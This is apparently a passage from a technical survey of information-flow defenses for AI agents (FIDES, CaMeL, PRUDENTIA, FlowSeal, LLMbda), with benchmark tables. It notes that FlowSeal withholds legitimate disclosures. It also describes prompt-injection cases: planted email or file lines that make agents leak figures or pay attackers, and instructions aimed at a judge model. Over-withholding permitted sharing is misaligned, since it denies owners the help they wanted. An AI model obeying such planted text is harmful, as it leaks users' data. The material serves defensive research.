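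| What | The agent may tell a landlord whether Alex's balance covers the rent, but not the balance | A stranger's email makes the agent tell the landlord |
| Who | Only Alex may decide to send a file outside the company | Alex sends the wrong file |
| Where | Customer records may leave only through a tool that removes names | An outsider chooses which records go through the tool |
| When | The agent may send the sales report once the company has announced its results | The report includes notes that the company never announced |

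Sabelfeld and Sands describe an attack that exploits such a gap. A shop's software may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, but the rule doesn't specify who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick a different four each time learns all 16 digits after four purchases.

A rule about what a program releases can be very precise. One definition, delimited release, names an expression e that the program may reveal and requires everything else to stay hidden. If s₁ ∼ s₂ again means that two states contain the same public data, a program P must satisfy

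s₁ ∼ s₂ and e(s₁) = e(s₂) together imply P(s₁) ∼ P(s₂).

Suppose the rent is $1,500 and e is the answer to "Does the balance cover the rent?" The answer is yes for a balance of $1,600 and for one of $90,000, so the landlord must receive the same message in both cases. A message that gave the balance would violate the rule.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose several principles for checking such definitions. One of them, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not hide another leak. An approval request can violate this principle if Alex approves the visible text of a message while an external image in it leaks other data.

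The two researchers leave out a fifth question, why a program releases information, because designers settle it before anyone writes the code. An office agent receives many requests that its designers did not foresee, so the reason for a release often becomes clear only during the task. Unlike a rule about labels, a person who approves a message can take that reason into account.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

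Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, addressed the question of who controls a release. Under robust declassification, an attacker who interferes with a system must learn no more about its secrets than one who only watches. For an agent, interfering usually means planting text. Let P[a] be the agent's behavior when the attacker has planted text a. Then for every pair of states with s₁ ∼ s₂ and every two texts a and b,

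P[a](s₁) ∼ P[a](s₂) implies P[b](s₁) ∼ P[b](s₂).

If one text fails to reveal the difference between two secrets, no other text may reveal it.

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to answer a contractor's email and attach the plan for Project X. If the contractor's email is harmless, the reply is the same whatever the project's budget is. If the email contains a hidden line asking for the budget and the assistant complies, the reply depends on the budget. The contractor has learned a secret by changing the email, so the assistant violates robust declassification. Sending the plan does not violate it, because Alex chose to release the plan and the contractor's wording did not affect that choice.

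Cecchetti and colleagues distinguish between an attacker influencing the decision to release something and an attacker changing the data the program is about to release. In the contractor's case, a planted line could make the assistant send a file Alex wanted to keep private, or it could replace the project plan with the budget in a message Alex did want to send. Programming languages that enforce robust declassification prevent both by requiring the decision and the data to be sufficiently trusted.

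The trusted action policy does much the same for agents when a designer accepts it in place of permitted flow, and it has the same limitation. Sabelfeld and Sands note that robust declassification treats every leak as intended unless an attacker can affect it, so it permits the accidental reply to Marco.

### The matching limit on endorsement

Endorsement can undermine robust declassification. Once a program endorses an attacker's text, the text counts as trusted and can influence what the program releases. The definition of robust declassification in *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) permits some endorsements but does not cover programs that endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then declassify it.

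Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they both trust, and the labels on the bids prevent either bidder from reading them before the end. Suppose Alice bids $100. The attack then works as follows:

1. Bob's software takes Alice's bid, adds $1 and labels the result as Bob's bid. It can do this without showing Bob either number, because the result is as secret as Alice's bid.
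2. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, as it endorsed Alice's, so that it can use the bid to decide the auction.
3. The auctioneer declassifies both bids and announces that Bob has won with $101.

Bob never read Alice's bid before the announcement, and the auctioneer was supposed to publish both bids. The mistake was endorsing a bid that could depend on information Bob should not have had.

To prevent this, Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse data only if the people who could have written it may also read it. If W is the set of possible writers and S the set of permitted readers, the condition is roughly

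W ⊆ S.

In the auction, each bid would need a label that lets its bidder read it. Bob's software could then no longer base his bid on Alice's, because Bob may not read hers. Declassification thus requires data to be trusted enough, and endorsement requires it not to be too secret.

The researchers call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is nonmalleable if an attacker cannot turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning. They prove that in a small programming language enforcing both rules, data that an attacker can influence but not read stays secret and untrusted.

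Under this rule, Alex should endorse a stranger's original email, before the model combines it with anything secret. Suppose the email's readers are {Alex, the stranger}. The stranger wrote it and may read it, so Alex can endorse it. But if the assistant reads the email together with Priya's sales figures and writes a draft, only Alex may read the draft, although the stranger could have influenced it. The stranger might have planted an instruction to hide the figures in what looks like a reference number. If Alex endorsed the draft and the assistant then sent it to the stranger as a trusted message, the figures would leak.

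### Approving a call or endorsing its source

When Alex approves a tool call the software has stopped, Alex makes one of these exceptions by hand. If the call failed the permitted flow check, the approval declassifies the message for its recipients. If it failed the trusted action check, the approval endorses the model's choice of action. The exception covers only that call, and the labels on the underlying data stay the same. Alex could instead change the label on a source, which would affect everything the agent later does with that source.

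| | Approving one call | Endorsing a source | Declassifying a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person considers | A proposed action with its details | Whether the agent may act on the text | Whether more people may read the text |
| What changes | The call runs once | Later actions can rely on the source | Later messages can include the document |
| Main drawback | Many requests | A planted instruction gets in with the rest | The agent may share it in a situation nobody considered |

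PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user for endorsement as well as approval. In their example, an email from an untrusted source contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can complete all ten items after a single request.

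Endorsement doesn't always save effort. If Alex only wants to hear what is on the list, the agent takes no consequential action after reading it, so a request to endorse the email would be unnecessary. PRUDENTIA hides untrusted text from its main model until the model requests it, and the model then chooses whether to seek endorsement or accept an untrusted context. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA's whole design, which includes more than endorsement, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

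Replacing separate approvals with one endorsement reduces security. Suppose nine of the ten items are genuine and the tenth tells the agent to send a customer list to an outside address. With separate approvals, Alex would see that address in a request just before the message went out, whereas endorsement requires Alex to notice the problem while reading the email, before the agent has worked out which actions the items require. An attacker can also include text that an email program does not display, so the endorsement request should show the email exactly as the model will read it.

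Endorsement can also remove a check on confidentiality if a message has to satisfy only one of the two policies, as in PRUDENTIA. Suppose the assistant has already read Priya's sales figures when Alex endorses the to-do email, which includes an item to update Marco on the quarter. The context is trusted, so the software sends Marco the figures without checking whether he may read them. Alex agreed to let the agent act on the email, but the endorsement has in effect also declassified the figures. A designer can avoid this by requiring every message written after an endorsement to satisfy the permitted flow policy.

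Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option to declassify data but decided against it. They argue that whether the agent should disclose private information often depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask about individual calls. For example, Alex might want the assistant to give the sales figures to the company's auditor. If Alex made the figures public to allow this, the assistant could later include them in a reply to Marco. Adding only the auditor to the permitted readers would be safer, but the assistant could still send the auditor the figures in a later, unrelated message.

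Their argument also applies to endorsement, though less strongly. Alex may trust a supplier's email as a list of tasks but not as a source for a new bank account number. PRUDENTIA's endorsement does not make this distinction, because it marks the text as trusted for every later action. The ten-item example works well if all the items are routine. If one involves a large payment, it makes sense to endorse the list but still require approval for the payment.

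### Answers that carry only a few bits

A designer can make an exception safer by limiting how much information it lets through. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight options carries at most 3. Sabelfeld and Sands treat how much information a program releases as part of the question of what it releases.

Costa and colleagues build this idea into the labels of FIDES. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads the restricted text and answers a question from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call. The software forces the answer into a format that the planner specified, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text, and adds the format to the answer's label. A policy can therefore let a consequential action depend on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not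 on a paragraph from the same email. The format limits how much of a secret the answer can reveal and how much an attacker can influence the next step.

Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming emails into a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The sender of an email might trick the model into choosing the wrong category but can't put their own text in the subject line. This protection works only if the program checks that the model's answer is one of the allowed categories before endorsing it.

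The limit applies to one answer, but several answers together can reveal much more. If an agent answers k questions with n options each, the answers can carry up to k × log₂ n bits. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, so 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, as are 12 choices among eight options. The software therefore needs to limit the total information released about each secret, as well as the information in each answer. It also needs to limit the total influence of each untrusted source.

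How fast the information comes out also matters. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a rule that lets a program compare a secret with a guess. Someone who can keep guessing will eventually learn the whole secret, but this takes much longer than reading it directly. For a four-digit PIN, it could take 9,999 wrong guesses to be certain. Limiting the number of guesses makes such a rule much safer.

However, the number of bits in an answer does not measure the harm it can do. If an agent asks whether an email confirms that a manager approved an invoice, a false yes carries only one bit but could cause a $10,000 payment. A limit on bits suits low-stakes questions, such as how to categorize a message. If a payment depends on the answer, Alex should see the evidence or approve the payment.

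### Endorsement that cannot release secrets

The sales figures were accidentally released to Marco because the policy allowed trust to override confidentiality. Garby and colleagues keep the two separate in LLMbda, whose `endorse` operation can relax only the integrity part of a label. Endorsing an email's category labelled "untrusted, {Alex}" changes the label to "trusted, {Alex}", so Marco still may not read it.

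LLMbda's version of noninterference provably holds for confidentiality no matter what untrusted data an attacker supplies or how often a program endorses it. The theorem would also cover the reverse case, so if a designer added an operation that relaxed only confidentiality, using it could not make untrusted data count as trusted.

The theorem does not limit the damage to integrity. An agent that endorses a false account number may send money to the wrong person, even if it reveals no secret. The theorem also covers only what happens to the labels, so tools still have to check them. A tool that sends secret data because the context is trusted makes a separate exception for confidentiality, which the theorem does not protect against.

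Endorsed text can create a further problem in LLMbda because models can write program code while the agent is running. If a program endorsed this code, the code could endorse more data, including code that makes further endorsements. Garby and colleagues describe a way to prevent such chains without changing their proofs.

They also measured how much endorsement helps an agent complete simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. Their agent, Randori, writes a program for the user's task, including any endorsements, before it sees outside data. An attacker therefore cannot influence which data the program endorses. They ran 16 tasks three times each, without attacks:

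| Model | Completed with endorsement | Completed without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

The gain is similar for both models, but with so few tasks, it could be partly due to chance. None of the attacks on these two models succeeded, with or without endorsement. The researchers tested a third model, GPT-5.2, only with endorsement, and attacks succeeded in two of its 432 attacked runs. Endorsement may therefore add some risk, but the test is too small to show how much.

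### A model that judges what may leave

Approving each release takes a person's time, and bounded answers are too short to convey most messages. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) instead use a second language model to decide whether a message reveals protected information. Their system, FlowSeal, combines this model with ordinary label tracking.

The owner of some private records first registers them with a list of people who may receive them. Software between the agent and its tools then notes which records the agent reads. When the agent tries to send or share something, the software follows these steps:

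1. If the owner has marked the recipient as trusted, send the message. If the owner has marked the recipient as untrusted, block it.
2. Otherwise, find the records that the agent has read and the recipient may not see. If there are none, send the message.
3. If there are any, give the second model those records and the proposed message, and have it answer "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the answer is "safe", send the message. If it is "blocked", stop the message and tell the agent how to request the owner's consent.

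An answer of "safe" from the second model overrides the restrictive label that the message inherited from the agent's context, which reduces the effects of label creep. The second model does not see the agent's conversation, so a requester cannot use it to persuade the model that a disclosure is harmless. Software outside the model starts the check, so the main agent cannot skip it.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal mainly in simulations, against eight sets of attacks. The attackers used ordinary-looking requests instead of planted commands. Some applied social pressure or claimed a false identity, while others made a disclosure look like routine work. FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items. On the three attacks the researchers designed themselves, it leaked 0.5% to 2.3%, while an agent that relied on detailed privacy instructions in its prompt leaked 43.8% to 75.6%.

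FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of five competing defenses completed 75.9%, but it leaked 13.3% to 54.7% of the sensitive items under the three new attacks. Other language models judged both the leaks and the completed tasks. Replacing the model that judged the leaks hardly changed the results.

The researchers also replaced the second model with fixed answers. When the software blocked every message that reached the third step, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because the simulated owners ignored requests for consent. When the software allowed every such message, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items under one of the attacks. In this test, label tracking was useless with nobody to approve exceptions, and adding the second model made it practical.

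Shim and colleagues prove that FlowSeal lets no protected information reach an unauthorized recipient unless that model wrongly labels a message "safe". They report that the model sometimes misses paraphrased information and sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a record by name. It also checks each message separately, so an agent could reveal a secret in several pieces that each look harmless.

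Prompt injection, which the researchers excluded from their tests, is a further concern. The proposed message may contain an attacker's instructions to the second model, and these would reach it even if it never saw the conversation. If such an instruction worked, the attacker would control the decision to release data, which robust declassification forbids. A rule that compares recipients with permitted readers does not have this weakness, because it does not use the message's text.

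FlowSeal also withheld information that it should have shared. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the owners would have agreed if asked, but the agent completed only 32.7% of the disclosures with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with four competing defenses. This was mainly because the agent asked the owners for consent less often when using FlowSeal.

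## Agent designs that keep untrusted text from the planner

An agent needs fewer exceptions if untrusted text never reaches its planner. In the basic loop, the planner reads everything a tool returns. Many tasks don't require this, because the agent can pass text from one tool to another without showing it to the planner.

### Two models and named variables

The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two language models. The planner can call tools but doesn't read untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software stores the text and the quarantined model's answers in variables, and gives the planner only the variables' names.

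Costa and colleagues combined this pattern with labels in FIDES, which extends the basic loop as follows:

1. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label of each field with the context label.
2. If a field would make the context label more restrictive, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planner the name. It leaves the other fields visible.
3. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later call. The software swaps in the stored content just before running the call, and the argument keeps the content's label.
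4. The planner can put a question about a variable to the quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions.
5. If the planner has to read a variable itself, it calls a tool named `inspect`, and the context label rises.

The looser version of the trusted action policy allows calls that combine a trusted choice of tool with an untrusted argument.

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to Priya. The calls below follow an example by Costa and colleagues, with simpler names:

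| Call | What the planner receives | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(3)` | The name `emails` | Trusted |
| `query_llm("Summarize these", emails)` | The name `summary` | Trusted |
| `send_message("Priya", summary)` | A confirmation | Trusted |

The planner chose all three calls and the recipient using only Alex's request. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward Alex's mail to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The instruction could still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary.

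Using variables does not make the summary less confidential. It may go only to people allowed to read all three emails, so the message fails the permitted flow policy if Priya isn't one of them. If the designer accepts the trusted action policy instead, the software sends the message anyway, as it would send the sales figures to Marco.

### When the next step depends on the text

In the second, harder example, Alex asks the assistant to check the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The planner cannot decide whether to create the event without learning something about the emails.

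| Call | What the planner receives | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_emails(3)` | The name `emails` | Trusted |
| `query_llm("Is there a meeting request?", emails, yes/no)` | The name `answer` | Trusted |
| `inspect(answer)` | "Yes" | Untrusted, but only a yes-or-no answer |
| `query_llm("Extract the details", emails, event format)` | The name `details` | Unchanged |
| `create_event(details)` | A confirmation | Unchanged |

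If the answer is no, the planner stops after the third call. If it is yes, the last call fails a strict trusted action policy, because an untrusted answer led to it. The software must then ask Alex for approval, unless the designer makes an exception for bounded answers such as yes or no. With that exception, a stranger can put a meeting in Alex's calendar and choose the time and the guests. In their tests, Costa and colleagues required the tool that adds participants to an event to satisfy both policies.

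They call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, ending in one fixed reply, solves it whatever the data contains. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, such as all the mailboxes Alex might have, and let T(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works in every case. The summary task qualifies because the same three calls work for any mailbox, with variables standing in for the contents. The meeting task is data-dependent. One mailbox requires a call to `create_event` and another requires that there be no such call, so no single sequence works for both.

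Data-dependent tasks limit what these agents can do alone, because outside text has to affect the planner's choice, whether through a bounded answer, an endorsement or an untrusted context. A more capable model can use variables more skillfully, but an email from an outsider is still untrusted.

The planner can prepare for both outcomes of the meeting task. But if Alex asks the assistant to do whatever is on a supplier's to-do list, the planner cannot list the possible steps in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the dual-model pattern has no solution for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deepest open problem for such defenses is tasks in which the agent must take a consequential action based on untrusted text, because an attacker can try to deceive the user who is asked to endorse the action.

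### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, pairing every user task with every injection task in the same suite. Each injection task has a goal that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. The planted text named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to use. The planner was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The table gives the number of successful attacks by AgentDojo's scoring, with the number that remained after the researchers reviewed them in parentheses:

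| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 160 (152) | 20 (0) |
| Variables that the planner can never open | 12 (0) | 14 (0) |
| FIDES | 23 (21) | 3 (0) |

Hiding text prevented most attacks even without policy checks. The remaining 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the FIDES planner from opening a variable and acting on what it read. With policy checks, no attack that broke the policies succeeded against any agent, including the basic loop. The benefit of FIDES over a basic loop with checks is therefore in the tasks it can complete.

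The review excluded attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful even though the software blocked the call. It also excluded attacks in which the planted text only changed the wording of a reply, for example by recommending a visit to a place the attacker chose. The second exclusion is debatable, because a traveler might follow the recommendation.

The labels also favored the defense, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company labeling its own data doesn't know where attackers will plant text.

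The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks. Each cell lists the result for GPT-4o, then for o1, a reasoning model. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

| Suite | Data-dependent tasks | Basic loop, no checks | Basic loop, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75.0% / 70.0% | 37.0% / 48.0% | 59.0% / 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% / 82.0% | 73.0% / 75.0% | 41.0% / 68.0% |
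| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% / 96.2% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 52.5% / 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% / 87.6% | 20.0% / 17.1% | 47.6% / 54.3% |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic loop in every suite except travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, so hiding text brought little benefit there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels it did not need, which made its context untrusted.

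If FIDES completed every data-independent task and no others, it would score about 56% on banking and 57% on Slack. With o1 it scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so a better model could improve little on these scores under the same policies. In the office and travel suites, where the same calculation gives 95% and 90%, most of the failures came from how the model handled the task.

This ceiling is only approximate, because AgentDojo sometimes counts a correct guess as a success. One banking task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the untrusted descriptions. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. FIDES allowed this because the planner had read nothing untrusted.

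Costa and colleagues had the software block any call that broke a policy. A product could instead ask the user whether to allow the call, which would let it complete more tasks but require more approval requests.

### Writing the whole plan first

The FIDES planner chooses one call at a time, while CaMeL's writes its whole program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of such a program, adapted here:

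```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Priya's address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "The meeting is at three")
```

The interpreter calls the quarantined model on the second line. Text planted in the channel cannot add a fourth line. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection cannot add a tool call under this pattern.

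Untrusted text can still change a value. A message in the channel might persuade the quarantined model that Priya's address is one the attacker controls. The answer would have the required format, so the program would send its message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value. Nikolaou and colleagues describe this record as listing the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, that checks these records and allows or denies the call. In the example, a policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

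A program can also contain branches, so the planner could write "if there is a meeting request, create the event" without learning whether there is one. An outsider could still control whether the event gets created by sending an email. *SPA* describes another agent that plans first. Its software gives every call inside a branch the same trust label as the branch's condition. If the condition is untrusted and the call requires trust, the software rejects the plan before running any of it.

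Nikolaou and colleagues add a similar advance check to CaMeL. Their software converts the program into a model of all its possible paths and tests them against rules about the order of events. One rule for a security team forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If a plan lacks the approval step, the software can detect this at the start and send the planner a description of the failing path so it can fix the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation.

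### Randori and ELBA

Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, also plans first. Restrictions from a failed attempt carry over to the next, so Randori tests draft programs on made-up accounts and files, which contain nothing untrusted, and runs only the finished program on the real ones. This also prevents a failed draft from making a payment that the next draft repeats.

Across all three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a file, whose contents the attacker has replaced. Randori had endorsed the file because the labels would otherwise have blocked the payment.

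Many of the 1,296 runs did not test Randori's checks. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack requires a tool call or file that would never appear in a program for the user's task. Planning first defeats nearly all of these attacks without any labels. The other 47 pairings, which account for 423 of the runs, are a better test of the checks, and they include both successful attacks.

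CaMeL's result on one task in the banking suite illustrates the problem with data-dependent tasks. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With CaMeL's policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, which would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who could edit the file would therefore control the agent, even though the planner never read it.

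With its policies enabled, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs without an attack with each of two models. Randori completed 36 with GPT-5.2 and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. The comparison is tilted toward Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points or more.

ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' system for language-based agent control, does not have to plan everything first. The model writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types specify what a program may do as well as what data it handles. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it goes beyond its permissions. For example, a developer can define a type for citations that only a trusted database can supply, so a program that tries to save an invented citation fails the check.

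An ELBA program can also start a second agent to read untrusted data. This resembles the dual-model pattern, but a quarantined model can only return an answer, while the second agent keeps its tools and can use them to respond to what it reads, within the limits of its label. The second agent's answer comes back in a sealed form that the first agent can pass on without opening.

### Results with newer models

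Several groups have run these designs with models from 2026. The table compares the share of tasks completed without attacks, before and after turning on the data-flow policies:

| Agent | Suite and models | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking: GPT-5.2, MiMo-v2.5 | 32 and 34 of 48 | 18 and 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL | Slack: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
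| ELBA | Slack: the same four models | 14 to 18 of 21 | 8 to 10 of 21 |
| SPA | All four suites: GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% |

Strict policies still reduce task completion, even with newer models. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL, but still fewer than half, and it took about three times as long to run. For SPA, the policies reduced successful attacks from 0.4% of 949 runs to none, but completion fell by nearly half. Most of the additional failures occurred because the plan used an untrusted result as an argument to a tool that required trusted data. *SPA* suggests setting separate trust requirements for each argument, which the looser trusted action policy in FIDES already does in part.

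Hiding text can also confuse a planner. Kravchenko and colleagues compared two configurations of FIDES on the AgentThreatBench benchmark, using policies they wrote themselves. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The configuration that only tracked labels completed 55.8% to 72.5% of tasks under ordinary prompts. Adding variables and a quarantined model lowered the completion rate for all three models, to between 26.7% and 65.8%.

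Their own system, APPA, isolates untrusted text in temporary branches. In each branch, a copy of the agent reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format, and the software then discards the copy. On a set of longer office tasks, APPA using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of runs with branches and 56.5% without them. Isolation can therefore be very useful when an agent must keep working after reading untrusted text, which few AgentDojo tasks require.

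### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

These tests used fixed sets of attacks, an approach that had made earlier defenses look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues object that no one has yet systematically and independently tested designs such as CaMeL and FIDES against attackers who adapt to them.

Models also now resist AgentDojo's attacks too easily for the benchmark to reveal much about a defense. An agent can resist every AgentDojo attack because its model recognizes them, even if its policies do nothing. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks with the policies off. *Environment Steering* left closed frontier models out of its tests because they consistently resisted attacks like AgentDojo's, and it reports that Opus 4.8 identified one as "a classic prompt-injection attack". Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo for the same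 reason. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models complied at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

The objection is weaker against a fixed rule than against a detector, because no wording in the text can make a program read an "untrusted" label as "trusted". An attacker has to find data with the wrong label, a harmful action that the policy allows, or a decision that still depends on a model. A fixed set of attacks may not test any of these.

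Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading tool results. The researchers targeted this model with planted text that described the harmful action as a routine step someone had already authorized, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions.

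The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the same model wrote Progent's rules. The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran three times:

| Suite | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

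Adapting the attack did not raise its average success rate. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

In this test, one handwritten attack failed to defeat one defense on a weak model. The attack may have been weak, so the result does not establish that the defense is strong. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey the planted text in the first place. They did not try the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have helped settle the question. They also did not use automated optimization to find better wording, or try to cause harm using only actions that Progent already allowed. The three runs were nearly identical repetitions, so their close agreement is little evidence about other tasks or attacks. The researchers work for a company that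 sells security tools for agents, although they describe these limits candidly.

The result is even less informative about FIDES, CaMeL or LLMbda. Unlike these designs, Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, and the attack targeted a rule-writing model that they lack. An adaptive attacker would need a different approach against them, such as planting text in a field that the company labels as trusted or steering the quarantined model's answers.

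Another way to test a fixed rule is to assume the attack on the model has already worked. Zhou and colleagues did this by forcing ELBA's agents to obey planted instructions, and *Bounded Agents* describes a test that inserts the attacker's tool calls directly. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, so it is better evidence about the policies than a low attack success rate. But such a test still takes the attacker's goals from the benchmark, and it would miss an attack whose goal the policies allow, such as putting a false payment deadline in Alex's summary.

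## How many approvals data-flow rules remove and how well people judge the rest

An agent that asks for approval whenever a call breaks a data-flow policy adds to its user's burden with each request, and its security depends on how well the user answers. Kolluri and colleagues, who built PRUDENTIA, proposed two measures of how much an agent depends on its user's approval.

### Measuring approvals

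HITL load (from "human in the loop") is the number of approvals an agent needs, added up over the tasks it completes. TCR@k (from "task completion rate") is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. If there are n tasks and vᵢ is the number of calls that need approval in the agent's attempt at task i, then

HITL load = sum of vᵢ over the completed tasks,

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

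Suppose Alex gives the assistant four tasks:

| Task | Approvals needed | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the morning's email | 0 | Yes |
| Move a meeting | 1 | Yes |
| Answer three suppliers | 3 | Yes |
| Plan a trip | 6 | No |

The HITL load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, because the assistant completes one task in four without approval. TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. More approvals would not raise TCR further, because the assistant fails to plan the trip even with them.

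The six requests from the failed task do not count toward the load. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept repeating calls that broke the policy, and they assume a user would notice and stop the agent. A real user would still have to answer a few of those requests first, so the measure somewhat understates the interruptions. It also makes an agent that completes fewer tasks look better, so it means little without the completion rate.

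These measures show that earlier tests of data-flow defenses made an unequal comparison. The tests allowed the secured agent no approvals but let the unsecured agent take any action, which amounts to unlimited approvals. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent completes 62.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with unlimited approvals, and FIDES completes 50.1% with none, so security appears to lower task completion by 12.4 percentage points. If the basic agent has to ask before every consequential action, as many products do, it completes only 24.3% of the tasks without approval. With unlimited approvals for both, FIDES completes 64.3%, slightly more than the basic agent.

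A data-flow policy should be compared with what the user would otherwise do. It would remove requests for people who approve each action. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. For the people running those sessions, a data-flow policy would add requests or prevent some tasks, but it would also give them protection they currently lack.

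### Results on AgentDojo

PRUDENTIA adds planning to FIDES, which hides untrusted text from its planner. In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes the policy that applies to it, and the planner can see the label of its own context. Before the planner opens hidden text, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make afterward. It can also ask the user to endorse the text.

The table gives the HITL load on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs without attacks:

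| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, approval for every consequential action | 59.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Basic loop, approval only if labels break the policy | 39.4 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 23.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 7.3 |

The next table shows the share of tasks completed with no approvals, then with any number:

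| Agent | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop, approval for every consequential action | 28.0% / 72.2% | 24.3% / 62.5% | 32.8% / 70.1% | 35.1% / 72.3% |
| Basic loop, approval only if labels break the policy | 38.4% / 72.2% | 35.5% / 62.5% | 42.5% / 70.1% | 43.4% / 72.3% |
| FIDES | 50.3% / 56.3% | 50.1% / 64.3% | 53.2% / 75.7% | 57.1% / 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 42.5% / 61.4% | 59.1% / 69.8% | 59.4% / 73.2% | 72.7% / 80.0% |

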